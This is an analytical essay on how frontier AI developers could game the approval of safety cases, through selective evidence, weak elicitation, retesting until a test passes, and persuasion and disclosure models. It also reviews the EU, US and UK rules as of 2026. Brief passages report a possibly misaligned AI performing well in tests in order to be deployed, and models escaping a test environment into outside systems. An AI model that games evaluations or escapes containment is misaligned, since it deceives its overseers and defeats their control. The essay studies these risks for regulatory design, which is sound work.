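# How AI developers could game the approval of safety cases, and which rules counter it

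## What a safety case is and why a developer gains from having it accepted

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence behind each step. Companies that run nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways write them, and in those industries a regulator must approve the case before it licenses the company to build or operate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, safety had mostly meant following design rules, which critics said gave companies little reason to assess the safety of a whole system themselves. Writing a safety case requires a company to make that assessment.

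Researchers, governments and AI companies have since taken an interest in safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Under the strictest proposals, a developer (the company that builds the AI system) may not train or release a model until a public authority has accepted its safety case. The developer writes the case, knows far more about the model than anyone who will read the case, and earns money if it is accepted. The developer may therefore raise the chance of acceptance in ways that make neither the system safer nor the case more accurate. This is called gaming, even when it is unintentional.

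### A small example

Take an invented company that wants to sell access to a new model, M, through its website for twelve months. The authority's worry is hacking. Much shortened, the company's case runs:

- Top claim: for the next twelve months, M will not enable an unskilled person to break into a hospital's computer network.
  - Sub-claim 1: M lacks the skill to carry out such a break-in or to coach a beginner through one. Evidence: M attempted 200 hacking exercises and solved 9, none of them among the 40 hardest.
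  - Sub-claim 2: no customer can make M much more skilled within the twelve months. Evidence: M stays on the company's servers, where customers cannot copy or retrain it; and when engineers gave M extra software tools it solved 14 exercises, again none of the hardest.

Buhl and colleagues name four parts of a safety case, and the example has all four. The objective is the top claim. The argument is that the top claim holds if both sub-claims do. The evidence is the test results and the description of the servers. The scope is the conditions under which the case holds: twelve months, access through the website, and no retraining. If the company later wants to let customers retrain M, it needs a new case. The company bears the burden of proof throughout, because readers of a safety case start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

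A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, breaks a step of the case. For example, the testers allowed M only one attempt at each exercise, but a real attacker can try a thousand times. Suppose M can solve each of the 40 hardest exercises about once in fifty attempts. With one attempt at each, the chance that it solves none of them, which is the company's reassuring result, is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. With a hundred attempts at each, M would solve about 35 of the 40 on average. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, and the company in the example has done very little of it.

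More testing would settle that doubt, but other doubts are harder to settle by testing. Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective under which the yearly chance of an event killing a thousand people or more must stay below one in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about thirty million years of operation without such an event. No developer has such a record, so the safety case has to rest mostly on argument, which the reader has to judge.

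### From application to decision

An approval regime is a set of rules under which a training run or release may not start until the authority has accepted its safety case. The developer writes and files the case. A reviewer examines it and reports to the authority, which decides whether to accept it, reject it or ask for more. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides. Buhl and colleagues want the reviewer to ask whether the sub-claims imply the objective and whether the evidence supports the sub-claims, and to check some of the evidence directly, for instance by re-running a few tests. For M, that could mean picking twenty exercises and allowing a hundred attempts at each. In nuclear energy, the regulator commonly comments on early drafts as well, which should improve the case but also teaches the applicant what the regulator prefers to see.

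Much depends on what happens when the authority does nothing. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts that the US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Under such a deadline, an applicant gains from anything that uses up the reviewer's time.

A developer files the safety case for a training run before the model exists, so nobody can yet put M through 200 exercises. Salvador proposes a scheme based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. Any model above a high computing threshold would need a Training Authorization, which would record the details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and verification of the agreed safety and security measures. During the monitored run, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the applicant would plan experiments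 to meet each one, then carry them out after training ended.

At the first gate, the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do, based on earlier or smaller models. Salvador notes that some capabilities have appeared in unpredictable jumps, so an honest forecast can be badly wrong. When the developer files the safety case, a slanted forecast looks the same as an honest one. By the time tests of the finished model show that the forecast was wrong, the developer has already spent the money and has the model.

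### What acceptance is worth

In 2024, by Salvador's figures, the most capable models each cost over $100 million to train, and the trend pointed to a $1 billion run by 2027. Suppose M costs $1 billion to train and should bring in $3 billion in its first year. Before training, acceptance is worth $2 billion to the company, because a refusal would save the cost of the run. After training, it is worth $3 billion, because a refusal no longer saves anything. The company's incentive to win acceptance is therefore strongest at release. Money already spent should not affect the decision, but managers who have to explain a billion-dollar write-off seldom disregard it.

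Delay costs a developer money even if its safety case is eventually accepted. A model keeps its lead for a limited time, so a month spent on further questions is mostly a month of sales lost for good, about $250 million for M. A developer that volunteers an awkward result and then waits while the reviewer investigates may also see a less forthcoming competitor launch first. Salvador lists intense competition among the reasons AI companies skimp on safety, and adds that the technology rewards few people but puts many at risk.

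The developer also has some interest in an honest safety case. No company wants its product to shut down a hospital, and an honest case helps managers find faults before customers do. But the company would bear only part of the damage from a disaster while collecting all the revenue.

Besides money, the writers' own belief in the model influences the case. Many of them have worked on the model for months and sincerely think it safe and useful. They have little desire to run the experiment that might prove them wrong, and few outsiders know enough to design it for them. Buhl and colleagues see it as an advantage that safety cases put responsibility on the developer, which has more information, resources and AI expertise than the regulator. That seems right, but the developer's greater knowledge also means that an outsider will struggle to notice what it has left out.

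### Deceit, motivated reasoning and neglect

Suppose the company truthfully writes in its case that M solved 9 of 200 exercises "under our standard protocol". Quite different events could have led to that statement.

An engineer may have deliberately deceived reviewers by running every exercise a hundred times, seeing M solve most of the hard ones, and reporting only the first attempts. Or the team may have engaged in motivated reasoning. They saw a low score and accepted one attempt as a fair test, but would have looked for a fault in the exercises if the score had been high. People who reason this way believe what they write. The cause may also have been neglect, if somebody copied the protocol from last year's model, for which one attempt was enough, and nobody reconsidered it.

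A reviewer who has only the document cannot tell which of these happened, and the difference matters for the choice of rules. A penalty for lying applies only if the engineer lied and somebody can prove what the engineer knew. Repeating the test with a hundred attempts exposes the error however it arose.

A developer can game a safety case by selecting evidence, which means reporting the results that favour the case and leaving out those that do not. This selection can begin long before the writing, when the developer chooses tests and decides how much effort to put into elicitation. For example, a company that gives M only one attempt avoids producing bad results from later attempts. A developer can also leave the evidence unchanged and influence how the reviewer reads it, for example by putting the single-attempt limit in an appendix or by opening with the conclusion to exploit confirmation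 bias (the tendency to notice what fits a belief one already holds).

Paper safety refers to documents that describe a system as safe without having led anyone to examine whether it is. It can occur without anyone intending to deceive. The best-known account is the Nimrod review, the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft. A developer can also try to influence the people involved in approval by choosing and paying the reviewer, hiring from the authority's staff, or lobbying the ministers to whom the authority answers. The extreme case is capture, in which a reviewer or authority serves the interests of those it oversees.

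Buhl and colleagues leave open whether fixed rules would be harder to game than safety cases. Rules have loopholes, and industry can lobby while officials draft them. Reviewing a safety case depends on judgement, so an inadequate case will sometimes pass, and an official who wants to favour a company has more room to do so. An authority that never has to specify good practice itself may also remain dependent on industry for its knowledge.

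### How near the law came by December 2026

No law in the EU, the UK or the US required developers to have a safety case accepted before a training run. Several arrangements have some elements of such a requirement, mostly for releases.

A safety framework is a developer's own policy for assessing and limiting the risks of all its frontier models. By Buhl and colleagues' count, sixteen companies had committed to publishing one by late 2024, and four had done so. A framework can provide the basic structure of a safety case, but the developer would still have to argue that following it makes a given model safe enough. The developer sets the framework's thresholds, judges whether it has met them, and can rewrite them.

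The European Union has gone further by placing legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, which have applied under its AI Act since August 2025. Developers of the riskiest models can meet their duties by following a Code of Practice. Signatories of the Code send a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, around the time they put a model on the market. The report contains their risk assessment and their reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable, so it closely resembles a safety case. Signatories do not have to wait for the Office to accept the report before they release the model.

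The Office gained new powers over developers on 2 August 2026, when the rules became enforceable. It can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk. The Office still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Gao writes that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of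 its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

Some US states have passed disclosure laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act. Neither law requires developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

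The federal position is less clear. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release, according to Cameron (2026), *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. Yet in the same month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users had got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that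 the White House finalized its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September.

By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that requires approval before release, as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. If this is right, a voluntary review had become something like a permission requirement within six months, on terms that outsiders had little chance to examine. The paper also reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Two other proposals, the draft SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by then.

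Britain has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no statute. The institute examines models by agreement with the companies and is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report of 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements and recommends closing all of them. The gaps include no safety evidence before release, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, weak controls on training and internal use, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The government's response has so far been softer. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk, and asked the companies to be transparent (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).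 He told the Commons Liaison Committee that such experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

### For and against approval

Salvador argues for a full approval regime. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so an authority would have few applications to read. Developers build their models in much the same sequence of steps, which provides natural points for checks. An approval regime also makes companies disclose information they would otherwise keep to themselves. Salvador adds that approval has worked in aviation, and in 2024 credited the FAA's process with a record of only two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, over more than ten million flights a year. Since then, a collision over Washington in January 2025 has killed 67 people. The count also never included the two Boeing 737 MAX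 crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, although the FAA had certified that type of aircraft. Flying remains very safe, but an authority that accepts a flawed safety case also endorses its flaws.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), doubt that the approval method used for drugs suits AI, at least in a simple form. A drug is a fixed substance, whereas a model changes with each round of retraining and each new tool, so it is hard to define what the regulator has approved. Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to test for, while the uncertainty about frontier AI is deeper. The harm from AI can spread well beyond the user, and many separate actors help build and run it. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience with lighter forms of regulation could ease some of these problems.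 Salvador partly concedes the point, listing among the main obstacles the difficulty of writing a complete set of requirements and of devising reliable experiments for each. Gaps in the requirements and unreliable experiments would also give a developer intent on acceptance the most room to game the process.

Even an honest developer may be unable to make an adequate case for a more advanced model. The case for M rests on M being unable to do the harm, whether or not it would try. Buhl and colleagues expect that argument to fail as models improve, and they find no well-established methods for supporting the alternatives, such as showing that safeguards will hold or that the model can be trusted. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute similarly told the Prime Minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more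 powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Buhl and colleagues conclude that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until somebody can produce an adequate case. Under an approval regime, that would mean refusing every application for such a model, perhaps for years, while each applicant had billions of dollars at stake. Any approval in the meantime would be the result of a mistake or of gaming.

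## A model of persuading an authority to say yes

An authority can accept a large share of the unsafe systems that developers bring to it, even if everything it is told is true and it reasons correctly. Economists have shown how this can happen, mostly for courts and drug regulators, and their models also suggest which rules would help. The figures for AI developers below are illustrative.

### Choosing the test

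Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants a just verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report every result. A perfect investigation would lead to the conviction of 30% of defendants. He does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

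A developer can take the prosecutor's place in this model. Of every 1,000 systems that come before the authority, 700 are safe, and nobody can tell beforehand which. The authority accepts a system only if it is at least 80% sure that the system is safe, so without a test it would refuse them all. The developer designs a test that all 700 safe systems pass, along with 175 of the 300 unsafe ones. Exactly 80% of the 875 systems that pass are safe, so the authority accepts all 875.

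In general, write p for the authority's belief before the test, t for the belief at which it accepts (with p below t), and x for the share of unsafe systems that pass. After a pass, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the system is safe at

p / (p + (1 − p)x).

The developer loosens the test, raising the share x of unsafe systems that pass, until the chance that a passing system is safe falls to t, the lowest the authority will accept. At that point x = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)), where p is the chance that a system is safe before testing, and the share of all systems that pass, p + (1 − p)x, is p/t. No other test gets a larger share accepted, because the authority's beliefs after the test must average out to p. If it accepts a share a of all systems, each at a belief of t or more, then a × t cannot exceed p. With p = 0.7 and t = 0.8, the authority accepts 87.5% of all systems and 58% of the unsafe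 ones. With t = 0.95, it accepts 73.7% and 12%.

The hacking test that gave M a single attempt at each exercise roughly fits this pattern, since models that cannot hack pass it and so do many that can. A developer cannot set x precisely, but it chooses the number of attempts, the tools and the difficulty, and each choice affects x. The developer doesn't have to lie or even know that its system is dangerous, just as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor knows no more than the judge about whether the defendant is guilty.

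The developer never deceives the authority, yet the authority gains nothing from the test. After a pass, it is 80% confident that the system is safe, and 80% of the systems that pass are safe. After a fail, it is certain that the system is unsafe, and it is right. A threshold of 80% suits an authority for which accepting an unsafe system is four times as bad as accepting a safe one is good. If each safe system accepted earns one point, the 700 safe systems earn 700 points and the 175 unsafe ones lose 4 × 175 = 700. The total is zero, the same as if the authority had refused every system without reading its safety case. A perfect test would have earned it 700 points.

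The authority can do better by requiring more certainty than it needs. If it requires 95%, the developer has to tighten the test until only 37 unsafe systems pass. All 700 safe systems still pass, and the authority gains about 550 points. But the rule is hard to keep, because the authority expects to gain more by accepting a system that is 85% likely to be safe than by refusing it. A developer that expects officials to give way will design its test accordingly.

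Checking the developer's result helps the authority less if the developer expects the check. The authority is exactly undecided after a pass, so even a little more information is worth having, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out. Suppose the authority re-tests the systems that passed and catches a fifth of the unsafe ones, 35 out of 175, without flagging any safe ones. If the developer did not expect the re-test, the authority gains 140 points. A developer that did expect it can loosen its own test so that 219 unsafe systems pass. The re-test then catches 44 of them, 175 remain, and the authority gains nothing. The developer can fully offset the re-test in this way unless the re-test catches more than about 42% of unsafe systems.

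A board may do worse than a single official. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes a politician who designs a public test for a group that decides by vote. Each possible result persuades a majority, but different results can persuade different majorities, so the proposal always passes. Every voter can be strictly worse off than without the test.

### Keeping quiet about a result

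The prosecutor had to report what he found. By contrast, in models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981, the informed side may withhold information but may not lie. Even so, under certain conditions it cannot profit from hiding bad news.

Suppose a test gives each system a safety score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally common, and the authority permits a wider release the higher it believes the score to be. A developer can withhold its score but cannot forge it. If no developer published, the authority would assume that each had the average score, 50, so every developer with a higher score would publish. The remaining scores would then average 25, so every developer above 25 would publish too. This repeats, with the average halving each time, until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. A sceptical authority therefore learns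 all the scores without any law requiring disclosure.

This works only if the authority knows that a score exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when it does not, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the analysis in 1988. Say that half of developers have run the test, and that the other half have not and cannot prove it. Silence now has an innocent explanation. Let y be the score that the authority assumes for a silent developer. Anyone with a score below y keeps quiet. The silent are therefore the untested half, whose systems would average 50, and the tested developers below y, who average y/2. For the authority to be right on average, y must equal the mean of that mixture:

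y = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (y/100) × (y/2)) / (0.5 + 0.5 × (y/100)).

The solution is about 41. Developers withhold the worst 41% of results, so the authority treats a system that scored 5 as if it had scored 41. The authority also marks down developers that really have no result, from 50 to 41. Withholding declines only slowly as the authority becomes more certain that results exist. If 90% of developers have run the test, they withhold the worst 24% of scores, and if 99% have, they withhold the worst 9%.

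Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the authority knows which test the developer chose, and the developer cannot fake results, then letting the developer conceal results changes nothing. The first condition seldom holds for frontier developers, because they can run any number of tests in-house and outsiders seldom know which. Registering tests before they start would give the authority this knowledge.

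*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that commits to one public experiment and can then run others privately and show only the results it likes. The receiver does not know how many extra experiments the sender can run. If that uncertainty is large enough, and the sender would be tempted to run extra experiments after its ideal public one, the sender always does worse than if it could bind itself to the public experiment alone. Secret testing can therefore hurt a developer's credibility more than it helps the developer in other ways, which gives some developers a selfish reason to want registration.

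### Making a bad application unprofitable

An authority can also try to deter hopeless applications. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) considers an applicant that knows its product is bad. Applying costs it c, acceptance would earn it b, and the authority wrongly accepts such products with probability α. The applicant expects to gain α × b − c, so it stays away if α is below c/b. If acceptance is worth $10 billion and applying costs $50 million, the authority must keep α below 0.5% to deter the applicant.

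Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, used those two amounts to examine American drug approval, asking whether a company would profit from sending a placebo to trial. They simplified the rules into three protocols:

| Protocol | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected gain if approval is worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$44 million |
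| One trial with a stricter cut-off | 0.5% | $0 |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | $444 million |

For a drug worth $100 billion, a company testing a placebo would still have an expected profit of $13 million even under the two-trial protocol. Loose standards also change who applies. In a smaller example, Bates and colleagues assume that ineffective drugs have a 5% chance of approval and effective ones 80%. If a trial costs $10 million and approval brings $1 billion, companies with either kind of drug apply. If there are twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs do not work.

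Tetenov's own estimate is much looser, at about 15% for an average drug. He derives it in a later lecture, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017), by dividing an average trial cost of $119.2 million by an average benefit of $802 million. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, the figure falls to 2.7%. Bates and colleagues assumed cheap trials and very profitable drugs because a company that wanted to bluff would look for that combination. Frontier AI resembles their case more than it resembles the average drug.

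The tests that a developer would design for itself are far too lenient to meet these limits. Even with the stricter one, which 12% of unsafe systems pass, a $50 million application to release an unsafe system would have an expected return of $1.2 billion. Only the cost of the application can deter a developer, because it has already spent the money on training when it applies. If the tests and the safety case cost $30 million and first-year sales are worth $3 billion, the limit is a 1% pass rate for unsafe systems.

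An authority that cannot make its test accurate enough can change the other two numbers, the cost of an application and the benefit of approval. Raising the cost from $50 million to $500 million would lift the tolerable error rate from 0.5% to 5%, but would shut out smaller companies with safe systems. Fines after the event would reduce the benefit. Tetenov notes that repeated attempts don't get around the limit, because if one trial loses money on average, so do ten. But this assumes that each attempt costs the full amount, and rerunning a software test is cheap. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) makes a similar qualification, that a strict threshold discourages fishing for a good result only insofar as data are expensive to collect.

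An authority can grant approval in stages. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, work out rewards that grow with the evidence when an applicant can stop whenever it likes. They measure evidence as winnings from a bet against the claim that the product is bad. If the product is bad, a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing to 20, and at most a 1 in 400 chance of ever reaching 400. An authority could then allow a limited release worth $500 million when the evidence reaches 20, and a full release worth a further $10 billion at 400. A developer with an unsafe system would expect at most $25 million from each stage, whenever it chose to stop. If entry cost $50 million, the developer could not expect a profit.

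Some rules cannot work this way, whatever numbers the authority sets. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that an authority can exclude every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant (the set of non-compliant systems must also be closed, a technical condition). Checklists often fail the mixture condition. Suppose a service must refuse more than 70% of harmful requests in English and more than 70% in French. One model refuses 95% in English and 50% in French, and another does the reverse. Neither complies, but a service that sends each request to either model with equal probability refuses 72.5% in both languages. The service meets the rule, though neither model has become safer. An authority can forbid such mixtures, but then it will also turn away some providers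 that comply honestly.

In an early version of his paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) argues that the authority should be strict enough to deter every bad applicant, because the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited. An authority that expects a fair number of good applications should be somewhat more lenient and accept that a few slightly bad applicants will apply. Few companies can train a frontier model, so the assumption of an almost unlimited supply doesn't fit AI well for now. It would fit better if models advanced to the point where nobody could make an adequate safety case, since every application would then be bad.

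### Who runs the tests and who sets the standard

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models testing as a process over time. The developer pays for each test, both sides see the results, and their shared belief that the system is safe rises or falls. Testing ends when the belief rises to an upper standard S, where the authority accepts, or falls to a lower standard s, where the developer gives up because success is too unlikely to justify paying for more tests. The final beliefs must still average to p, so the share of systems accepted is (p − s)/(S − s).

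The standards depend on who holds which powers, and Henry and Ottaviani match three arrangements to the history of American drug law. In the early twentieth century a company could bring out a drug when it chose, and doctors could take it or leave it. The 1938 act let the Food and Drug Administration ask for more data. After the amendments of 1962 it could also fix its standard before the research began. The values of s and S in this table are invented, but Henry and Ottaviani prove that they come in this order:

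| Arrangement | Developer gives up at (s) | Authority accepts at (S) | Safe systems accepted, of 700 | Unsafe systems accepted, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer makes one final request | 0.30 | 0.80 | 640 | 160 |
| Authority fixes its standard in advance | 0.40 | 0.90 | 540 | 60 |
| Authority can always ask for more | 0.55 | 0.95 | 356 | 19 |

A developer that controls the process stops testing as soon as the authority would rather accept than refuse. If tests were free, it would also never give up, so s would be zero and the acceptance rate would be 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, the same rate that a developer gets by designing the test.

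An authority that can always ask for more evidence does so too often, because it does not pay for the tests. Developers foresee this and abandon many safe systems early. If the authority promises in advance to accept at a slightly lower standard, it gives up a little accuracy but developers keep testing for longer. With a fixed standard, the authority gains 300 points on the scale used earlier, compared with about 280 without one, and the developer wins acceptance far more often. Both sides are better off, so the power to demand more evidence works best with a published standard at which the demands stop.

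Henry and Ottaviani also reach a conclusion that favours industry. When they count the developer's profits and testing costs as well as the authority's interests, leaving the developer in control is best for society if tests or delays are expensive enough, or if the developer gains enough from approval. In AI, the developer's gain is a questionable reason to leave it in control, because a company may earn billions, far more than society gains, by launching a month before a rival and taking customers who would have been served anyway.

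If an authority does weigh testing costs and the applicant stands to earn a great deal, the model implies that the authority should commit to a tougher standard than it would otherwise apply, to discourage testing of weak candidates. It should also stop the least promising candidates before testing starts. Drug companies already face such a check before they may test on humans. Of 1,410 applications in 2013, the Food and Drug Administration put 8.9% on hold and eventually authorised about half of the held applications.

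All this assumes that the authority sees the research. Henry and Ottaviani say that their results still hold if the developer sees the findings first and chooses what to disclose, as long as the authority can observe how long the research lasted. If it can't, the developer can again hide a bad result by claiming to have no result.

### When the developer or the authority is mistaken

The cost of applying deters applicants that know their product is bad, but Bates and colleagues concede that drug companies seldom know this. Tetenov extends his argument to uncertain applicants. Under some technical conditions, if the applicant's own beliefs imply that the authority would lose by letting it try, then the applicant also expects to lose by applying. But he assumes that these beliefs are reasonable and that the authority would share them if it knew them. A team that has talked itself into trusting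 its model violates this assumption. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of acceptance, a $10 billion prize looks worth $8 billion, and no plausible fee will deter it. The only protection left is the accuracy of the test. An error rate of 0.5% would still let through only 1 in 200 such systems, while the 15% that deters bluffers with an average drug would let through 30 in 200.

The persuasion result applies just as strongly when a team deceives itself. A team that stops looking for problems once the score is reassuring produces the same loose test as a team that planned a loose test from the start.

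The developer may also be wrong about its system because the system misled it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) proposes using a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI to analyse safety cases that rest on tests. In the simplest version, the AI scores nothing unless the evaluator deploys it, and scores a point if it can then take the action it prefers. Such an AI has its own reason to do well in the test, so the developer could report every result in full and still misinform the authority.

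Authorities also make mistakes. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants played researchers who could slant the choice of a sample to win approval from others playing evaluators. The researchers behaved much as theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be the reason, because a fully rational receiver does no worse than break even.

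The harm can be large. Suppose an authority demands 95% certainty, and so counts a wrongful acceptance as 19 times as bad as a rightful one is good. It believes that 12% of unsafe systems pass the developer's test, but 58% do. It therefore accepts 875 systems expecting about 5% of them to be unsafe, when the true figure is 20%. At one point per safe system, the 700 safe ones add 700 points and the 175 unsafe ones subtract 19 × 175 = 3,325, so the authority would have done far better to refuse every application.

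## Choosing and shaping the evidence

An authority does the most damage when it believes a developer's test is stricter than it is, and a developer can loosen a test in many ways without making it look loose. The developer decides which tests to run, how hard to try to elicit the model's abilities, which version to test, when to stop, which score counts as dangerous and which results to report. It can usually defend each decision on its own, but the effects multiply. Suppose a thorough test would show a model solving 40 of 200 hacking exercises. The developer picks exercises that don't suit the model, allows few attempts, leaves out some tools, tests a slightly earlier version and reports the lower of two runs. If each of these five decisions cuts the score by a quarter, the reported score is about 9.

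### Repeating a test until it passes

A developer can make an unsafe system look safe by running a test several times and filing only the best result. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time. If the developer runs it ten times, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly passes the system is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the test gives a score, reporting only the best one has a similar effect. When ten scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the best is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

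| Independent runs | Chance of at least one wrong pass | Average best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 27 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5 |

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

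Singh and colleagues measured the effect of repetition alone by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The experiment had only two pairs, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site. But the gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way. If those are ordinary 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and a company that entered 27 identical copies could expect its best score to be about 20 points too high.

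Variants usually differ in quality, so the top scorer may really be better than the rest. If half the variation in scores comes from real differences and half from noise, then on average half of the winner's lead disappears in a new test. A reviewer can therefore remove most of the benefit of selection by retesting the chosen variant once on new questions and ignoring its original score.

A developer can also keep adding data to a single test and stop when it likes the result. If a standard statistical test has a 5% false positive rate, checking it after each of ten equal batches of data and stopping at the first significant result raises that rate to about 19%. Ten independent tests would raise it to about 40%, but here the increase is smaller because each check reuses the earlier data. The betting measure of Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas removes the advantage of choosing when to stop, since its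 guarantee holds no matter when the developer does so.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

Weak elicitation matters most when the safety case rests, as M's does, on the model's inability to do harm. If M solves an exercise, it has the ability, unless it made a lucky guess or the answer had leaked. If M fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Nearly all the errors from careless testing therefore make the model look less dangerous than it is, which favours accepting the safety case.

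The developer may want good elicitation when it makes a different kind of claim. Suppose M's company argued instead that a second model monitors M's conversations and catches attempts at hacking. The company would try to get the monitor to perform as well as possible, because a badly configured one would miss more attempts. When the company claims inability, it gains if M performs poorly in tests. It also gains from weak testing when it claims that M's safeguards hold, because the evidence is that testers failed to get past them, and testers who make less effort fail more often.

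Failures also prove less than they seem to. M failed all 40 of the hardest exercises on its first attempt at each. If every attempt has the same chance of success, that result shows with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 7%. If M had made a hundred attempts at each exercise and failed every time, the limit would fall to 0.075%. At that rate, an attacker who made a thousand attempts would still have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing alone can't prove that a model is incapable of a task, so at some point the developer has to argue that further effort would not help, and the reviewer has to judge whether the developer tried hard enough.

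Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) is candid about this problem. It argues in part that the company's models had weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks, but adds that "we lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities". Anthropic published the report voluntarily. Under an approval regime, a company could fail to win approval because it included such a caveat, and a competitor with equally weak elicitation could improve its chances by leaving it out.

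Anthropic's original safety framework would have required the company to slow down if a model crossed certain capability thresholds while the company lacked the matching safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the framework, said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. A developer under an approval regime would feel the same pressure but could not relieve it by rewriting the rule.

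### Testing a different product

A test may be sound but cover something other than what the company sells. The clearest examples come from the fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, in June 2017. The flames spread mainly through the building's outer panels, which were made of polyethylene between two thin sheets of aluminium. Arconic made the panels and sold them as Reynobond 55 PE. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how Arconic used tests of other products as evidence for Reynobond 55 PE.

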